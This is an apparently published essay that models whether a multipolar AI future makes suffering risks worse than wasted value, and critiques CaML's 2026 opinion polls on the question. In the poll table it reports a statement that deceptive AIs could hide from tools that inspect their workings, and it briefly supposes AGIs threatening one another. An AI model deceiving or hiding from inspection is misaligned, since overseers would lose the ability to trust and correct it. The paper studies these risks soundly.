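The calculation uses the same 2% chance of cruelty for every actor, but malevolent people may try harder than others to win sole power. The chance might then be 5% for a sole ruler and still 2% for the average leader of twenty powers, which would make the expected share 5% with one power and 2% with twenty. The calculation also leaves out threats between the twenty powers. If there is a 20% chance that one of them carries out a threat with its 5% of all resources, the expected share with twenty powers rises by 0.20 × 5% = 1 percentage point, to 3%. A single power is then the greater danger only if its ruler has more than a 3% chance of being cruel.

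Other powers could also intervene against a cruel one. If they discovered and stopped it 60% of the time, the expected share would fall from 2% to 0.8%. They might not need force, because most powers would lose little by agreeing to ban torture, and a few that cared strongly could press the rest to join. But a world might stay multipolar because defence is easier than attack, and strong defences would also protect a cruel power from intervention. An intervention that led to a long war could cause more suffering than it prevented.

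The humane powers could instead pay a cruel one to stop. If payment worked nine times out of ten, it would reduce the expected share from 2% to 0.2%. But payment also rewards any power that can appear cruel. Suppose some of the other powers start making the same threat for profit, a tenth of their demands fail, and the powers whose demands fail carry out the threat with all their resources. If more than about 18% of the other powers make the threat, the policy causes more expected suffering than it prevents.

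One commenter on the CaML poll expected even a good decentralised future to contain a lot of "mind crime", meaning the abuse of simulated minds, because those who would intervene wouldn't know about it. The same commenter found it hard to imagine a plausible future with fewer than about a hundred luxurious societies for every simulated hell. At that ratio, if the societies and hells are equally large and intense, the future is still net-negative for anyone who gives suffering more than 100 times the weight of happiness (k above 100). A humane single power could search for hidden abuse more thoroughly, but a cruel successor would inherit its surveillance system.

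The tie also depends on the assumption that each actor can do harm only in proportion to its resources. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for taking multipolar worlds more seriously, concedes that advanced biotechnology and cyberattacks might let many different actors threaten civilisation. If any one of twenty actors could ruin everything, and each had a 2% chance of doing so, the expected loss would be 33% of the future's value, compared with 2% for one actor. Suffering would follow this pattern only if a small power could start something that spread beyond its own territory, such as software that suffers and copies itself onto other people's computers.

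### Whether humanity's allies would prevent suffering

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a model of attack and defence to predict how many powers will emerge, and they also argue that humanity should hope for several. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it will be friendly to humans. If many survive, about 10% of them will be friendly, and humans could join a coalition with them, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

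How much this helps depends on how many aligned AGIs humanity needs. With twenty independent AGIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The chance of at least four is about 13%, a little better than the 10% chance with a single AGI. But the chance of at least five is only about 4%, so if humanity needs a quarter of the AGIs to be aligned, a single AGI is the better bet. As the number of AGIs grows, the aligned share settles near 10%, and the outcome depends entirely on whether that is enough.

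Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that persistent conflict could reverse their conclusion, because humans might die as bystanders in a long war between AGIs. A multipolar world may face a smaller risk every year instead of the one great risk of a unipolar outcome. If the annual risk of a war that wipes out humanity were 0.5%, for example, humanity would have less than a 10% chance of avoiding one for about 460 years. They still judge on balance that several powers are safer, but add that readers who disagree can reverse their recommendations.

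Safety here means that humans survive and keep some influence. The argument is much weaker when applied to suffering. A few strong allies may be enough to keep humanity alive, but they can't prevent an s-risk unless they also restrain every power that would cause one. And in a world where 10% of the AGIs care about humans and 90% don't, threats of suffering can be advantageous because the AGIs that don't care can use them against those that do.

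A multipolar world can make humanity more likely to survive but the future worse in expectation, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose a future under an aligned AGI is worth 100 and one under an indifferent AGI, with no minds left that can feel, is worth 0. A gamble on a single AGI with a 10% chance of being aligned has an expected value of 10, as does a peaceful multipolar world in which aligned AGIs hold 10% of the resources. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that somebody in the multipolar world carries out a threat with 5% of all resources, and that resources used this way do k times as much harm as they would do good under an aligned AGI. At k = 10, this subtracts 0.05 × 5 × 10 = 2.5, leaving 7.5. At k = 1, it subtracts only 0.25, which someone who puts special value on human survival could reasonably accept.

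The comparison also depends on what a misaligned single AI would do. If it is indifferent and creates no sentient minds, the unipolar gamble leads to extinction nine times out of ten but causes very little suffering. If even a small fraction of misaligned AIs are near misses, or run suffering subroutines throughout their territory, a multipolar world may be better on both counts.

### Reducing the number of powers as a policy

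The Effective Altruism Foundation once told a reader who asked about its research agenda that making the future less multipolar was one way to reduce s-risks, along with research on peaceful bargaining. It hoped such measures would be more robust than plans for specific scenarios, since nobody can predict future technology in enough detail. The agenda itself, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), left the effect of the distribution of power as a question to study. Clifton wrote that widely distributed power looked more dangerous at first glance, but that research on international relations gave a more complicated picture.

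The Center on Long-Term Risk grew out of the Foundation in early 2020. Its *Our plans for 2020* listed malevolence and accident alongside conflict as sources of s-risks, and the Center made malevolence its second priority for 2021. Today, its *About us* names two priorities, harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them, and neither requires changing the number of powers. The first includes work on sadism, spite and punitiveness in language models, which would matter with one power or with many. For the second, the Center promotes safe Pareto improvements, which it values because they can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power.

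There are good reasons to be wary of trying to create a single dominant power. An open campaign to do so could provoke the kind of preventive war that the Effective Altruism Foundation described in a discussion of its agenda, because every other power would expect to grow weaker. The ability to win such a contest also doesn't guarantee kindness, and people might not get a second chance to choose. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers a nation that could disable every other country's military, including its nuclear weapons, with minimal retaliation. It finds it implausible that several groups would gain such an advantage in turn without any of them using it to entrench its influence.

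A merger by agreement would avoid the war, but it would still need safeguards against tyranny. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that states share off-switches for AI and keep the right to intervene alone in extreme cases, so that the shared institution can't become a tyrant. If the members could stop the institution, the world would remain multipolar in the sense used here, while gaining some of a single power's ability to pause a race or enforce a ban.

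The number of powers could also be reduced without leaving only one. Going from twenty powers to two would reduce the number of pairs that could threaten each other from 190 to 1, and each power would still face another that might object to cruelty. But each would hold half of all resources instead of a twentieth, so a threat carried out in full could cause ten times as much suffering.

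## How to calculate and compare the expected losses

A simple model can show whether waste or suffering adds more to the expected loss in a multipolar world. The baseline future is worth 1. With probability p, rivalry wastes 90% of that value, leaving 0.1. With probability q, an s-risk occurs and the future is worth −M, where M is how bad that outcome is compared with how good the baseline is. Otherwise the world reaches the baseline. The outcomes are mutually exclusive, so p + q is at most 1.

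### The break-even point

Waste costs 0.9 units. The s-risk outcome costs 1 + M, because the future loses the whole baseline and then falls M below zero. The expected losses are therefore 0.9p from waste and q(1 + M) from s-risk, and s-risk causes the larger loss when

M > 0.9p/q − 1.

The table gives the break-even value of M for some invented probabilities.

| Chance of the s-risk outcome (q) | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
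|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 8 | 13.4 |
| 1% | 17 | 44 | 71 |
| 0.1% | 179 | 449 | 719 |

If p is 50% and q is 5%, the two expected losses are equal, at 0.45 each, when the outcome is eight times as bad as the baseline is good. Someone who lowers their estimate of q from 1% to 0.1% would need the outcome to be about ten times as bad as before to reach the same conclusion.

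The model leaves out extinction, which is a loss of exactly 1. Because this is close to 0.9, adding the probability of extinction to p is nearly as accurate as modeling it separately. Leaving out moderate losses is a bigger simplification, and Forethought's objection to treating all futures as either excellent or nearly worthless also applies here. A fuller version would list more outcomes, multiply each one's probability by 1 minus its value, and add up the results.

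### How large M could be

Suppose the best feasible future uses all resources for happiness, and the baseline is a fraction g as good. The s-risk outcome devotes a share y of all resources to suffering and leaves the rest worthless. If happiness and suffering are equally easy to produce, then

M = ky/g,

where k is the exchange ratio. MacAskill expects a future without a catastrophe to be less than a tenth as good as it could be, so let g be 0.1. A threat carried out with 5% of all resources then gives an M of 0.5 at k = 1 and 5 at k = 10. Even a universe that devoted everything to suffering would give an M of only 10 at k = 1.

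M can therefore be very large only if the exchange ratio is very high or suffering is much easier to produce than happiness. In a LessWrong discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk on s-risks, one reader concluded that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. Another reader disputed the "million times", at least as a ratio of expected values. The loss from extinction is 1 in this model, so the first reader's claim requires M to be about a million. If g is 0.1 and every resource is devoted to suffering, k would have to be about 100,000.

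### Subtracting the loss in a unipolar world

A single power could also cause an s-risk, so only the difference between the two worlds is due to multipolarity. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Multipolar | Unipolar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of waste | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Chance of the s-risk outcome | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Expected loss from waste | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
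| Expected loss from s-risk if M is 10 in both worlds | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Expected loss from s-risk if M is 10 with many powers and 20 with one | 0.55 | 0.84 | −0.29 |

In the multipolar world, the expected loss is 0.55 from s-risk and 0.45 from waste. But if M is the same in both worlds, having a single power instead would reduce the loss from s-risk by 0.11 and the loss from waste by 0.18, so most of the harm due to multipolarity is waste. For most of it to be s-risk, M would have to be above 0.9 × 0.20/0.01 − 1 = 17, about twice the threshold of 8 above which s-risk exceeds waste within the multipolar world.

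The last row allows for a cruel single power that controls far more resources than any one of several rivals could. The expected loss from s-risk is then lower in the multipolar world (0.55) than under one power (0.84). The multipolar world wastes more (0.45 compared with 0.27), but its total expected loss is still lower, at 1.00 compared with 1.11. Drescher's expected-loss claim could therefore be true of the multipolar world and still give no reason to prefer a unipolar one.

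### Drescher's numbers

In a forum post about the neglect of s-risks, Drescher guessed at some of these inputs. Drescher put the chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several AI systems become very powerful at around the same time, at about 90%, and called s-risks perhaps 1% to 10% as likely as that. Together, these imply an s-risk probability of roughly 0.9% to 9%. Drescher also gave a wider range, 0.1% to 10%, for the period up to shortly after superintelligence arrives, and in another passage estimated the s-risk probability at one tenth of the multipolar probability, calling this a "wild guess".

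The 90% estimate was based partly on the gradual progress between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The 1% to 10% estimate is based on the idea that once several powerful AIs exist, one failure of coordination can start a war. Even if most of them cooperate well, a single uncooperative system with perhaps 1% of the others' power might ruin things.

The break-even formula uses the chance of an s-risk within a multipolar world, so the right inputs are Drescher's original 1% and 10%, provided that all the s-risks come from multipolar takeoffs. If p is 50%, M must exceed 44 with the 1% figure and 3.5 with the 10% figure. Using 0.9% and 9% would count the 90% twice and give 49 and 4. Drescher is less worried about a takeover by a single AI, but admits this may be a mistake. If the chance of an s-risk under one power is well above zero, the break-even value rises as in the table above.

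A much larger number appears in the same discussion. Leaving probabilities aside, Drescher reports that work on s-risks beats other work on existential risk by a factor of 10¹². This factor combines importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and neglect (how little work others are doing). Drescher's other figures allow a rough reconstruction:

- Importance supplies about 300 million. Drescher would accept one second of extreme suffering in return for ten years of extreme bliss, and ten years contain about 315 million seconds.
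- Neglect supplies about 10, since Drescher estimates that a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment.
- Tractability would have to supply the remaining factor of about 330.

The exchange ratio accounts for more than eight of the twelve orders of magnitude, and Drescher calls it "highly unstable" because it changes so much from one imagined trade to the next. Replacing it with 10 would reduce the whole factor to about 33,000. Removing the tractability advantage as well would reduce the factor to 100, which a hundredfold difference in probability would cancel.

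This factor compares kinds of work, so it isn't suitable as a value for M. Also, at an exchange ratio of 300 million, one part in 300 million of extreme suffering would cancel out an otherwise blissful future, so hardly any future would have a positive value to serve as the baseline.

### Other published estimates

Few people have published a probability for s-risks, and the figures that exist measure different things.

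| Who | Estimate | Problem with using it as q |
|---|---|---|
| Drescher | 0.9% to 9% overall | Unclear how bad the outcome has to be |
| Tomasik | About 70% that space colonisation causes more suffering than it reduces | Doesn't count happiness |
| Sotala and Gloor | Comparable to extinction in probability | No number, and covers futures that are good overall |
| DiGiovanni | Worst s-risks much less likely than extinction | No number, and covers only the worst cases |

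With Tomasik's 70% and an M of 10, the formula would give an expected loss of 7.7 units, nearly all of it from futures that might not be net-negative.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a future in which humanity's descendants settle space is good in expectation, unless we give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things. They reason that powerful agents shape the world to suit their preferences, and that those preferences are much more likely to resemble ours or be unrelated to them than to be exactly opposed. Agents indifferent to our preferences could still do great harm as a side effect.

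They also modeled today's mixture of humans and animals spreading into space. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. Other uncertain assumptions in the model could also reverse the sign.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share after reflection as on opposite goals. A critic thinks we should expect a ratio of 10 to 1 at most, because people who mean well may spread life and suffering together. We can use these figures as rough ratios of happiness to suffering. If both are equally easy to produce, the future is net-negative for anyone who thinks it takes more than 40 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, or more than 10 using the critic's figure.

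A suffering-focused writer guessed that a nearly perfect future in space is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. But the writer also expects futures of almost pure suffering to be very rare, since most bad futures would include some happiness. The writer draws a rough line between people who should focus on preventing bad futures and those who should focus on creating good ones at an exchange ratio of 100, or 1,000 to be cautious. The ratio compares the most extreme suffering with the most extreme happiness, which nobody has experienced.

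*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* concludes that human extinction may be the lesser evil, given how bad the future could be. Its contributors agreed in advance to argue this side as part of an exercise in criticising popular views, so their conclusion is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from an open inquiry.

Someone who expects humanity's future to be bad may still prefer survival, because whatever replaces us might be worse. Let r be the chance that another civilisation settles our part of space if humans die out, and let x be how many times as bad its settlement would be as ours. If we count the harm from our own settlement as 1, the expected harm after extinction is rx, so survival is better only if x is greater than 1/r. If r were 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the other civilisation would have to be more than five times as bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz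 think it would probably be worse than ours, because it would share less of our culture and biology, but there is no evidence about how much worse.

### Small probabilities of enormous harm

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when the stakes have no limit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to return an infinite amount tomorrow. If the promise has any chance of being true, the expected gain is infinite, yet paying seems foolish. One response is to ignore extremely small probabilities, although any cut-off looks arbitrary.

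The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that s-risks aren't improbable enough for this to apply. Many separate routes lead to them. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, there could still be cruelty to animals on a cosmic scale. The mechanisms are also familiar. Tyrants have caused suffering deliberately, farms have caused it as a by-product, and it occurs in nature without anyone's involvement. Technology and a growing population could increase all three kinds of suffering. The Center accepts that nobody can calculate a precise probability.

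The argument from many routes is strongest if the routes are independent. Ten independent routes with a 0.5% chance each would give a 4.9% chance of at least one s-risk. If all ten happened together or not at all, the chance would be 0.5%. Many of the largest scenarios depend on sentient digital minds, so the routes are partly correlated and the true figure would lie between these two.

Drescher's 1% to 10% is far above the probabilities that people ignore. Most of us would insure a house against a 1% chance of fire. But the objection can still apply if the estimate of M includes much rarer and more extreme outcomes. Suppose one outcome has a 5% chance and M = 10, and another has a one-in-a-million chance and M = 1 billion. The common outcome contributes 0.55 to the expected loss and the rare one contributes 1,000. A forecaster should calculate the total with and without such rare outcomes.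 If s-risk dominates only when they are included, the conclusion is open to the same doubt as the mugger's offer.

### When even the sign is unclear

The difference between two uncertain numbers can be more uncertain than either of them. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1% to 10% in a multipolar world and 0.5% to 8% in a unipolar one. The difference could be anywhere from −7 to +9.5 percentage points. If M is 10, multipolarity could reduce the expected loss from s-risk by 0.77 or increase it by about 1.05.

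Philosophers call it cluelessness when we can't tell whether an action would make the distant future better or worse. DiGiovanni proposes focusing on persistent states, which are conditions that last a very long time once the world enters them, such as a permanent dictatorship. If some persistent states are more prone to s-risks than others, we only have to predict which one our actions make more likely, rather than everything that follows over millions of years. DiGiovanni also suggests helping later generations, who will know more, to prevent s-risks themselves. But it may still be very hard to tell which persistent states are more prone to s-risks, including whether a multipolar world is worse in this respect than a unipolar one.

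The problem also affects practical work. In *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, participants discussed whether research on teaching AI human values is risky because of near misses. One of them, who had spent a lot of time on AI safety, warned that people in the field have a motive to believe their work does more good than harm. It is easier to tell whether work does more good than harm when it removes one source of suffering and changes little else. For example, a surrogate goal that made a threat harmless without affecting who won would be good whichever kind of world turned out to be safer.

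### Dislike of risk

Some people reject expected value because they think the worst outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities alone give them. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that even someone who accepts the usual moral case for focusing on the distant future may give the worst outcomes this extra weight, and that doing so can favour earlier human extinction.

One simple rule shows how this could happen. Start with the worst outcome, then add each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. (Expected value uses the probability itself.) In the earlier example, there is a 5% chance of −8, a 50% chance of 0.1 and a 45% chance of 1. The expected value is

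−0.4 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.1,

which is slightly better than an empty future. Under the rule with squares, the value is

−8 + 0.95² × 8.1 + 0.45² × 0.9 ≈ −0.51,

which is worse than an empty future. Waste and s-risk contributed 0.45 each to the expected loss, but under this rule waste contributes 0.63 and s-risk about 0.88. This kind of caution strengthens the case for worrying about s-risks.

This comparison does not justify hastening extinction. Suffering-focused writers have argued against trying to do so because it would disregard everyone else's values, discredit efforts to reduce suffering, and make other catastrophes more likely. Not trying is also safer for anyone unsure which moral view is right.

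Caution can also lead to the opposite conclusion, because many people dislike spending a career on something that will probably make no difference. Drescher mentions a version of this worry, that it is hard to feel motivated by an outcome that isn't the most likely one, and offers no answer to it. But the worry is about the donor or researcher and doesn't reduce the expected loss. A large group of people can also share the risk. If a hundred independent projects each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

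### Disagreement about the exchange ratio

Even when every probability is fixed, which loss is larger can depend on the moral view. In the earlier s-risk outcome, 5% of resources produce suffering and the baseline is a tenth as good as it could be, so M = 0.5k. If p is 50% and q is 5%, the expected loss from waste is 0.45 for any k, because the wasted future contains no suffering.

| Exchange ratio k | M | Expected loss from s-risk |
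|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.55 |

S-risk has the larger expected loss for anyone whose k is above 16. MacAskill's range of 4 to 10 is below that threshold, but doubling q to 10% would lower the threshold to 7, which is within his range.

People who are unsure about k could average the losses across views. With 60% confidence in k = 1, 30% in k = 10 and 10% in k = 100, the average loss from s-risk is 0.39, a little less than the loss from waste. Moving five percentage points of confidence from k = 1 to k = 100 raises the average loss from s-risk to 0.51, which makes it the larger of the two. But these averages assume that a unit of happiness matters equally on all three views. If we assume instead that a unit of suffering matters equally on all three, the loss from waste is nearly five times the loss from s-risk. If the average includes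 a view that gives strict priority to preventing extreme suffering, that view overwhelms all the others, however little confidence anyone has in it.

Hardly anyone thinks that suffering matters less than happiness, so moral uncertainty about k = 1 mostly raises the weight on suffering. Nearly everyone can support measures that remove suffering while leaving the happiness in place. Preventing the future from happening would remove the same suffering, but only people with very high exchange ratios could regard that as an improvement.

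Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of keeping humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. When they assumed a 90% chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, this option was worth only 0.07. It adds little because descendants wise enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably settle space fairly well anyway.

### The size of a risk and the value of working on it

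The problem with the larger expected loss isn't always the better one to work on. A project's benefit is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss. With M at 10, p at 50% and q at 5%, s-risk has the larger expected loss, 0.55 against 0.45. Suppose a year's work on coordination could lower the chance of waste by 0.1 percentage points, while a year's work on s-risks could lower their chance by 0.005 points. The coordination work would prevent 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 units of expected loss, and the s-risk work would prevent 0.00005 × 11 = 0.00055. If the s-risk work could lower the chance by 0.01 points instead, it would prevent 0.0011 units and be the better choice.

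One reason to expect more progress on s-risks is that they are neglected, so the easiest opportunities may still be available. DiGiovanni points out that the field may be less neglected than it looks, because people with other motives already do some of the useful work, such as reducing political polarisation. Progress might also be easier because preventing an AI's worst behaviour could require only rough control over its preferences, much less than full alignment requires. But extra work makes a difference only if the problem is hard enough that other researchers wouldn't solve it anyway.

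Drescher makes a stronger claim for tractability, arguing that any reasonably rational AI should voluntarily adopt a good method of avoiding conflict because it would otherwise lose gains from trade. Alignment, by contrast, has to impose human values on systems that might not otherwise adopt them. A commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* objected that if all intelligent systems will avoid conflict, nobody needs to work on it. The work is useful only if some of them would fail without help and people can influence which kind gets built. Another commenter agreed that conflict between AIs should be a top priority but wouldn't use Drescher's argument for it, since AIs can disagree about which method of cooperation to use.

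The chance of one disaster also affects the value of preventing another. In a discussion of *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (2024), Nathan Barnard observed that a high existential risk doesn't by itself make work on that risk more important, because it lowers the value of the future. Another participant replied that bigger risks are usually easier to reduce. Both effects can be large. If survival leads to a future with an expected value of 0.1, as in the example about dislike of risk, removing a percentage point of extinction risk is worth a tenth as much as it would be if survival guaranteed the baseline.

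Estimates of a project's effect can also go wrong when they cover long periods. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises people who confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods, ignore the other dangers that remain, or neglect how populations change. The first mistake is just as easy to make with s-risks. If there were a 1% chance of an s-risk in each of the next ten centuries, the total chance would be about 9.6%. Eliminating the danger for this century alone would lower it to about 8.6%, a reduction of about a tenth. The project would achieve more if it also put the world into a lasting state in which the later risks were smaller.

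## How to ask people for the comparison and score their answers

Most of the inputs to these calculations are guesses, so it helps to know what other people would guess, especially those who have thought about the subject for years. But their answers are useful only if everyone answers the same question and people who expect a larger loss land further along the scale. The polls Drescher took part in have problems with both.

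### The June 2026 poll

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a nonprofit that tries to make AI systems more compassionate towards all sentient beings. To help plan its research, Brazilek and colleagues at CaML asked readers to vote on seven statements. The last was "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". Readers voted on a slider from full disagreement to full agreement, and many explained their votes in comments.

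The commenter PipFoweraker objected to "will" instead of "could", since nothing makes a poor outcome certain. Tidmarsh replied that the organisers had chosen "will" because people have very different intuitions about what "could" means. Full agreement meant "definitely true", and "30% disagree" meant "probably not". Tidmarsh had already acknowledged that s-risks do not fit this scale, and the organisers had found no good, simple way to deal with them.

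CaML does not appear to have published a tally of the votes on this statement, and the comments that Brazilek and colleagues received suggest that one would be hard to interpret. JulieGreen didn't know enough to agree or disagree. Zoe L expected fierce competition at first, followed by either a dominant winner or more cooperation, and averaged her short-term and long-term answers. Stanislav Krym expected a single system to emerge, as in the AI 2027 scenario, rather than a lasting multipolar world. His comment is about how long a multipolar world would last, whereas the statement is about what happens in one. Someone who thought a multipolar world would almost certainly waste all of the future's value, but expected it to end within a year, might not know where to put the slider.

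### Why agreement doesn't measure expected loss

Even if everyone had read the statement the same way, the slider would have put some people in the wrong order. In an imaginary example with two respondents, Ana and Ben, the baseline future is worth 1. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that rivalry will destroy just over 90% of that value, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of a future worth −10. Both otherwise expect no loss.

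| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing more than 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Size of that loss | 90% | 1,100% |
| Expected loss | 54% | 110% |
| Vote from −5 to +5, if agreement records credence | +1 | −4 |

Ben expects about twice as large a loss as Ana, but Ana agrees with the statement and Ben disagrees. Ben's vote can't go any higher, because Ben gives only a 10% chance to the future worth −10, which also counts as losing more than 90% of the value. If Ben follows Drescher and doesn't count terrible futures as "competing away" value, the vote falls to −5. The average vote doesn't show the size of the expected loss either. It is −1.5, which corresponds to a credence of 35%, while the average expected loss is 82%.

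Drescher seems to have noticed the problem and voted according to the size of the expected loss. After hearing that full agreement meant certainty, Drescher replied that there was no need to change any answers. The maximal vote is too high as a credence for someone who would only say that an s-risk "might" happen, but it is also the highest expected loss the slider can record. The votes alone therefore can't distinguish Drescher from a person who has never heard of s-risks and is certain that competition will waste nearly everything.

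Asking people directly what share of value they expect to lose would fix the order, but only if the scale had no upper limit, because a slider that stops at 100% can't record Ben's 110%.

### The second round

Tidmarsh had promised further polls asking more directly about s-risks. CaML opened them to the public on 30 July 2026, after a panel of 14 researchers had answered in private. The panel included Baumann, Drescher, Katz, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

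The panel voted on 14 statements. The wider community then voted on the same 14 and one more, casting 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. CaML's *What Is the Alignment Community Thinking* reports the results as a lean, which is the average response from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and a standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread.

| Statement, shortened | Community | Panel |
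|---|---|---|
| At the margin, s-risk work in AI matters more than x-risk work | Lean −1.2 | Lean +1.2, SD 3.2 |
| Progress on AI s-risks is good and research is on track | Lean −2.0; 3 of 73 agreed | Disagreed on average |
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | SD 3.1 | Divided |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide from tools that inspect their inner workings | 84% agreed | Lean +0.4, SD 2.6 |
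| Developers should promote compassion alongside traits such as honesty | Lean +2.4, SD 1.9; 89% agreed | Not asked |

The first two statements are about s-risk work, not about the size or probability of s-risks. A note beside the polls told people to consider where the next dollar is best spent, not which area is more important overall. So somebody could accept Drescher's whole argument and still disagree with the first statement because they think nobody knows how to reduce s-risks. Others may have disagreed because they think s-risks are far-fetched. One voter wrote that s-risk work is at least three orders of magnitude less concerned with reality than x-risk work.

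The low vote on progress is easier to interpret because both groups disagreed with the statement, and no community member agreed more strongly than +1.5. Respondents complained that the field lacks clear feedback and has few promising research directions. This supports the suspicion that s-risks are hard to work on, but it is weak evidence about how likely they are.

The panel's average of +1.2 is also rough. With 14 people and an SD of 3.2, its standard error is 3.2/√14, or about 0.86. If we treat the panel as a random sample of similar researchers, the average for all such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +3. The average also doesn't show that the panel was more divided on this statement than on any other, with some members strongly for it and others strongly against.

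### What the critics objected to

Howie Lempel pointed out that the panel wasn't a random sample of alignment researchers. By Lempel's count, about five of the 14 work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one works on astronomical suffering, and at least one more is unusually concerned with suffering. Lempel thought this was too important to leave to a caveat at the end. CaML accepted the point but added that people who have thought deeply about s-risks help to anchor the poll. The Effective Altruism Forum version now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks, but the LessWrong version doesn't.

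A few more or fewer suffering-focused panellists could reverse the result. Suppose, for illustration, that seven of the 14 were suffering-focused and voted +4 on average, while the other seven voted −1.6. The lean would then be

(7 × 4 − 7 × 1.6)/14 = +1.2,

as in the poll. With the same two averages but only one suffering-focused member, it would be (4 − 13 × 1.6)/14 = −1.2, exactly the community's lean. The choice of panel could explain the whole gap without any difference in expertise. The community wasn't a random sample either, because only users of the forum could vote, although CaML also advertised the poll on LessWrong and to readers of Astral Codex Ten.

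Vasco Grilo objected that the statements were too vague to forecast. One statement was that benchmarks would become useless, and Grilo's answer could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on whether this meant 90% or 99.9% of them. Grilo suggested clarifying each statement until it was clear enough for the forecasting site Metaculus to publish, and gave little weight to forecasts that people make in a few minutes about such hard questions. CaML replied that clearer statements could make the survey less accessible, which Grilo had also acknowledged.

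Other comments support Grilo. One respondent changed an answer considerably after learning what the organisers meant. Several people took a statement that animal suffering would "not persist" to mean that it would fall to zero, which some thought possible only if all animals died. An organiser explained that a 99.9% reduction would count as close to full agreement. People also disagreed about what counts as an s-risk. CaML found that one voter included ordinary animal suffering, while another excluded anything better than death, such as permanent mindless bliss.

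The panel and the community saw slightly different versions of the poll, because CaML added clarifications after the panel's feedback. The poll's slider instructions are also ambiguous. The organisers wrote that "% agree is your % credence", but the scale has percentages on both sides of neutral. Someone with a credence of 30% might choose "30% agree", which counts as +1.5, or the point 30% of the way along the whole scale, which is −2. Tidmarsh's explanation in June fits the second reading.

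Another fault, which CaML itself mentioned, is that a vote of 0 can come from someone who has studied the question and thinks the chance is 50%, or from someone who has no idea. If 40 people vote −2 on average and 40 others choose 0 because they don't know, the overall lean is −1, half the lean among people with an opinion. A separate "don't know" button would prevent this.

### A better questionnaire

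A questionnaire that avoids these faults has to collect the parts of the comparison separately and leave the multiplication to the organisers. It could have five steps:

1. Describe one baseline future in words and give it the value 1, with an empty future at 0. Everyone should use the same description, so that nobody substitutes a personal ideal.
2. Describe a multipolar and a unipolar world at a fixed date, and ask for the chance of each.
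3. For each world in turn, ask for the probabilities of several bands of outcomes, including ones worse than an empty future. The probabilities have to add up to 100%.
4. Ask separately for the exchange ratio.
5. Calculate the expected losses for each person, and only then compare people.

The third step is easier to get right if each band states the amounts of happiness and suffering but not how they balance. The answers below are invented, with amounts expressed as multiples of the happiness in the baseline future.

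| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Chance if multipolar | Chance if unipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the baseline | 1 | 0 | 40% | 52% |
| Mostly happy, with a large suffering minority | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20% | 12% |
| Good but nearly all value wasted | 0.05 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 10% | 22% |
| Mostly suffering | 0 | 0.5 | 4% | 3% |
| Extreme suffering on a vast scale | 0 | 5 | 1% | 1% |

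Multiplying each amount by its probability gives an expected happiness of 0.5725 and an expected suffering of 0.09 in the multipolar world. The unipolar world has 0.621 and 0.077. With the exchange ratio k, the expected values are

multipolar: 0.5725 − 0.09k

unipolar: 0.621 − 0.077k

so the multipolar world is worse by 0.0485 + 0.013k. The first term is lost happiness and the second is extra suffering. At k = 1, about four fifths of the difference is lost happiness. At k = 10, nearly three quarters of it is suffering. The two are equal when k is about 3.7. The organisers can work this out for any k, including one that the respondent rejects, and so find out whether two people disagree about the facts or about the moral weights.

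The June statement could not have shown this. At k = 1, this respondent gives a 40% chance to losing more than 90% of the value in a multipolar world, which corresponds to a vote of −1. At k = 10, the mostly happy future is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it also counts as losing more than 90% of the value. The chance rises to 60% and the vote to +1, although the respondent's expectations about what will happen haven't changed.

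Organisers should also ask how bad the average future in the worst band would be, because that band has no lower limit. If the respondent's average for that band were 50 instead of 5, expected suffering in the multipolar world would be 0.54, six times as much.

The exchange ratio is also hard to ask about. Drescher's own figure varied greatly between imagined trades, so it is better to offer several trades and record the range. Organisers should separately count anyone who answers that no amount of happiness is enough.

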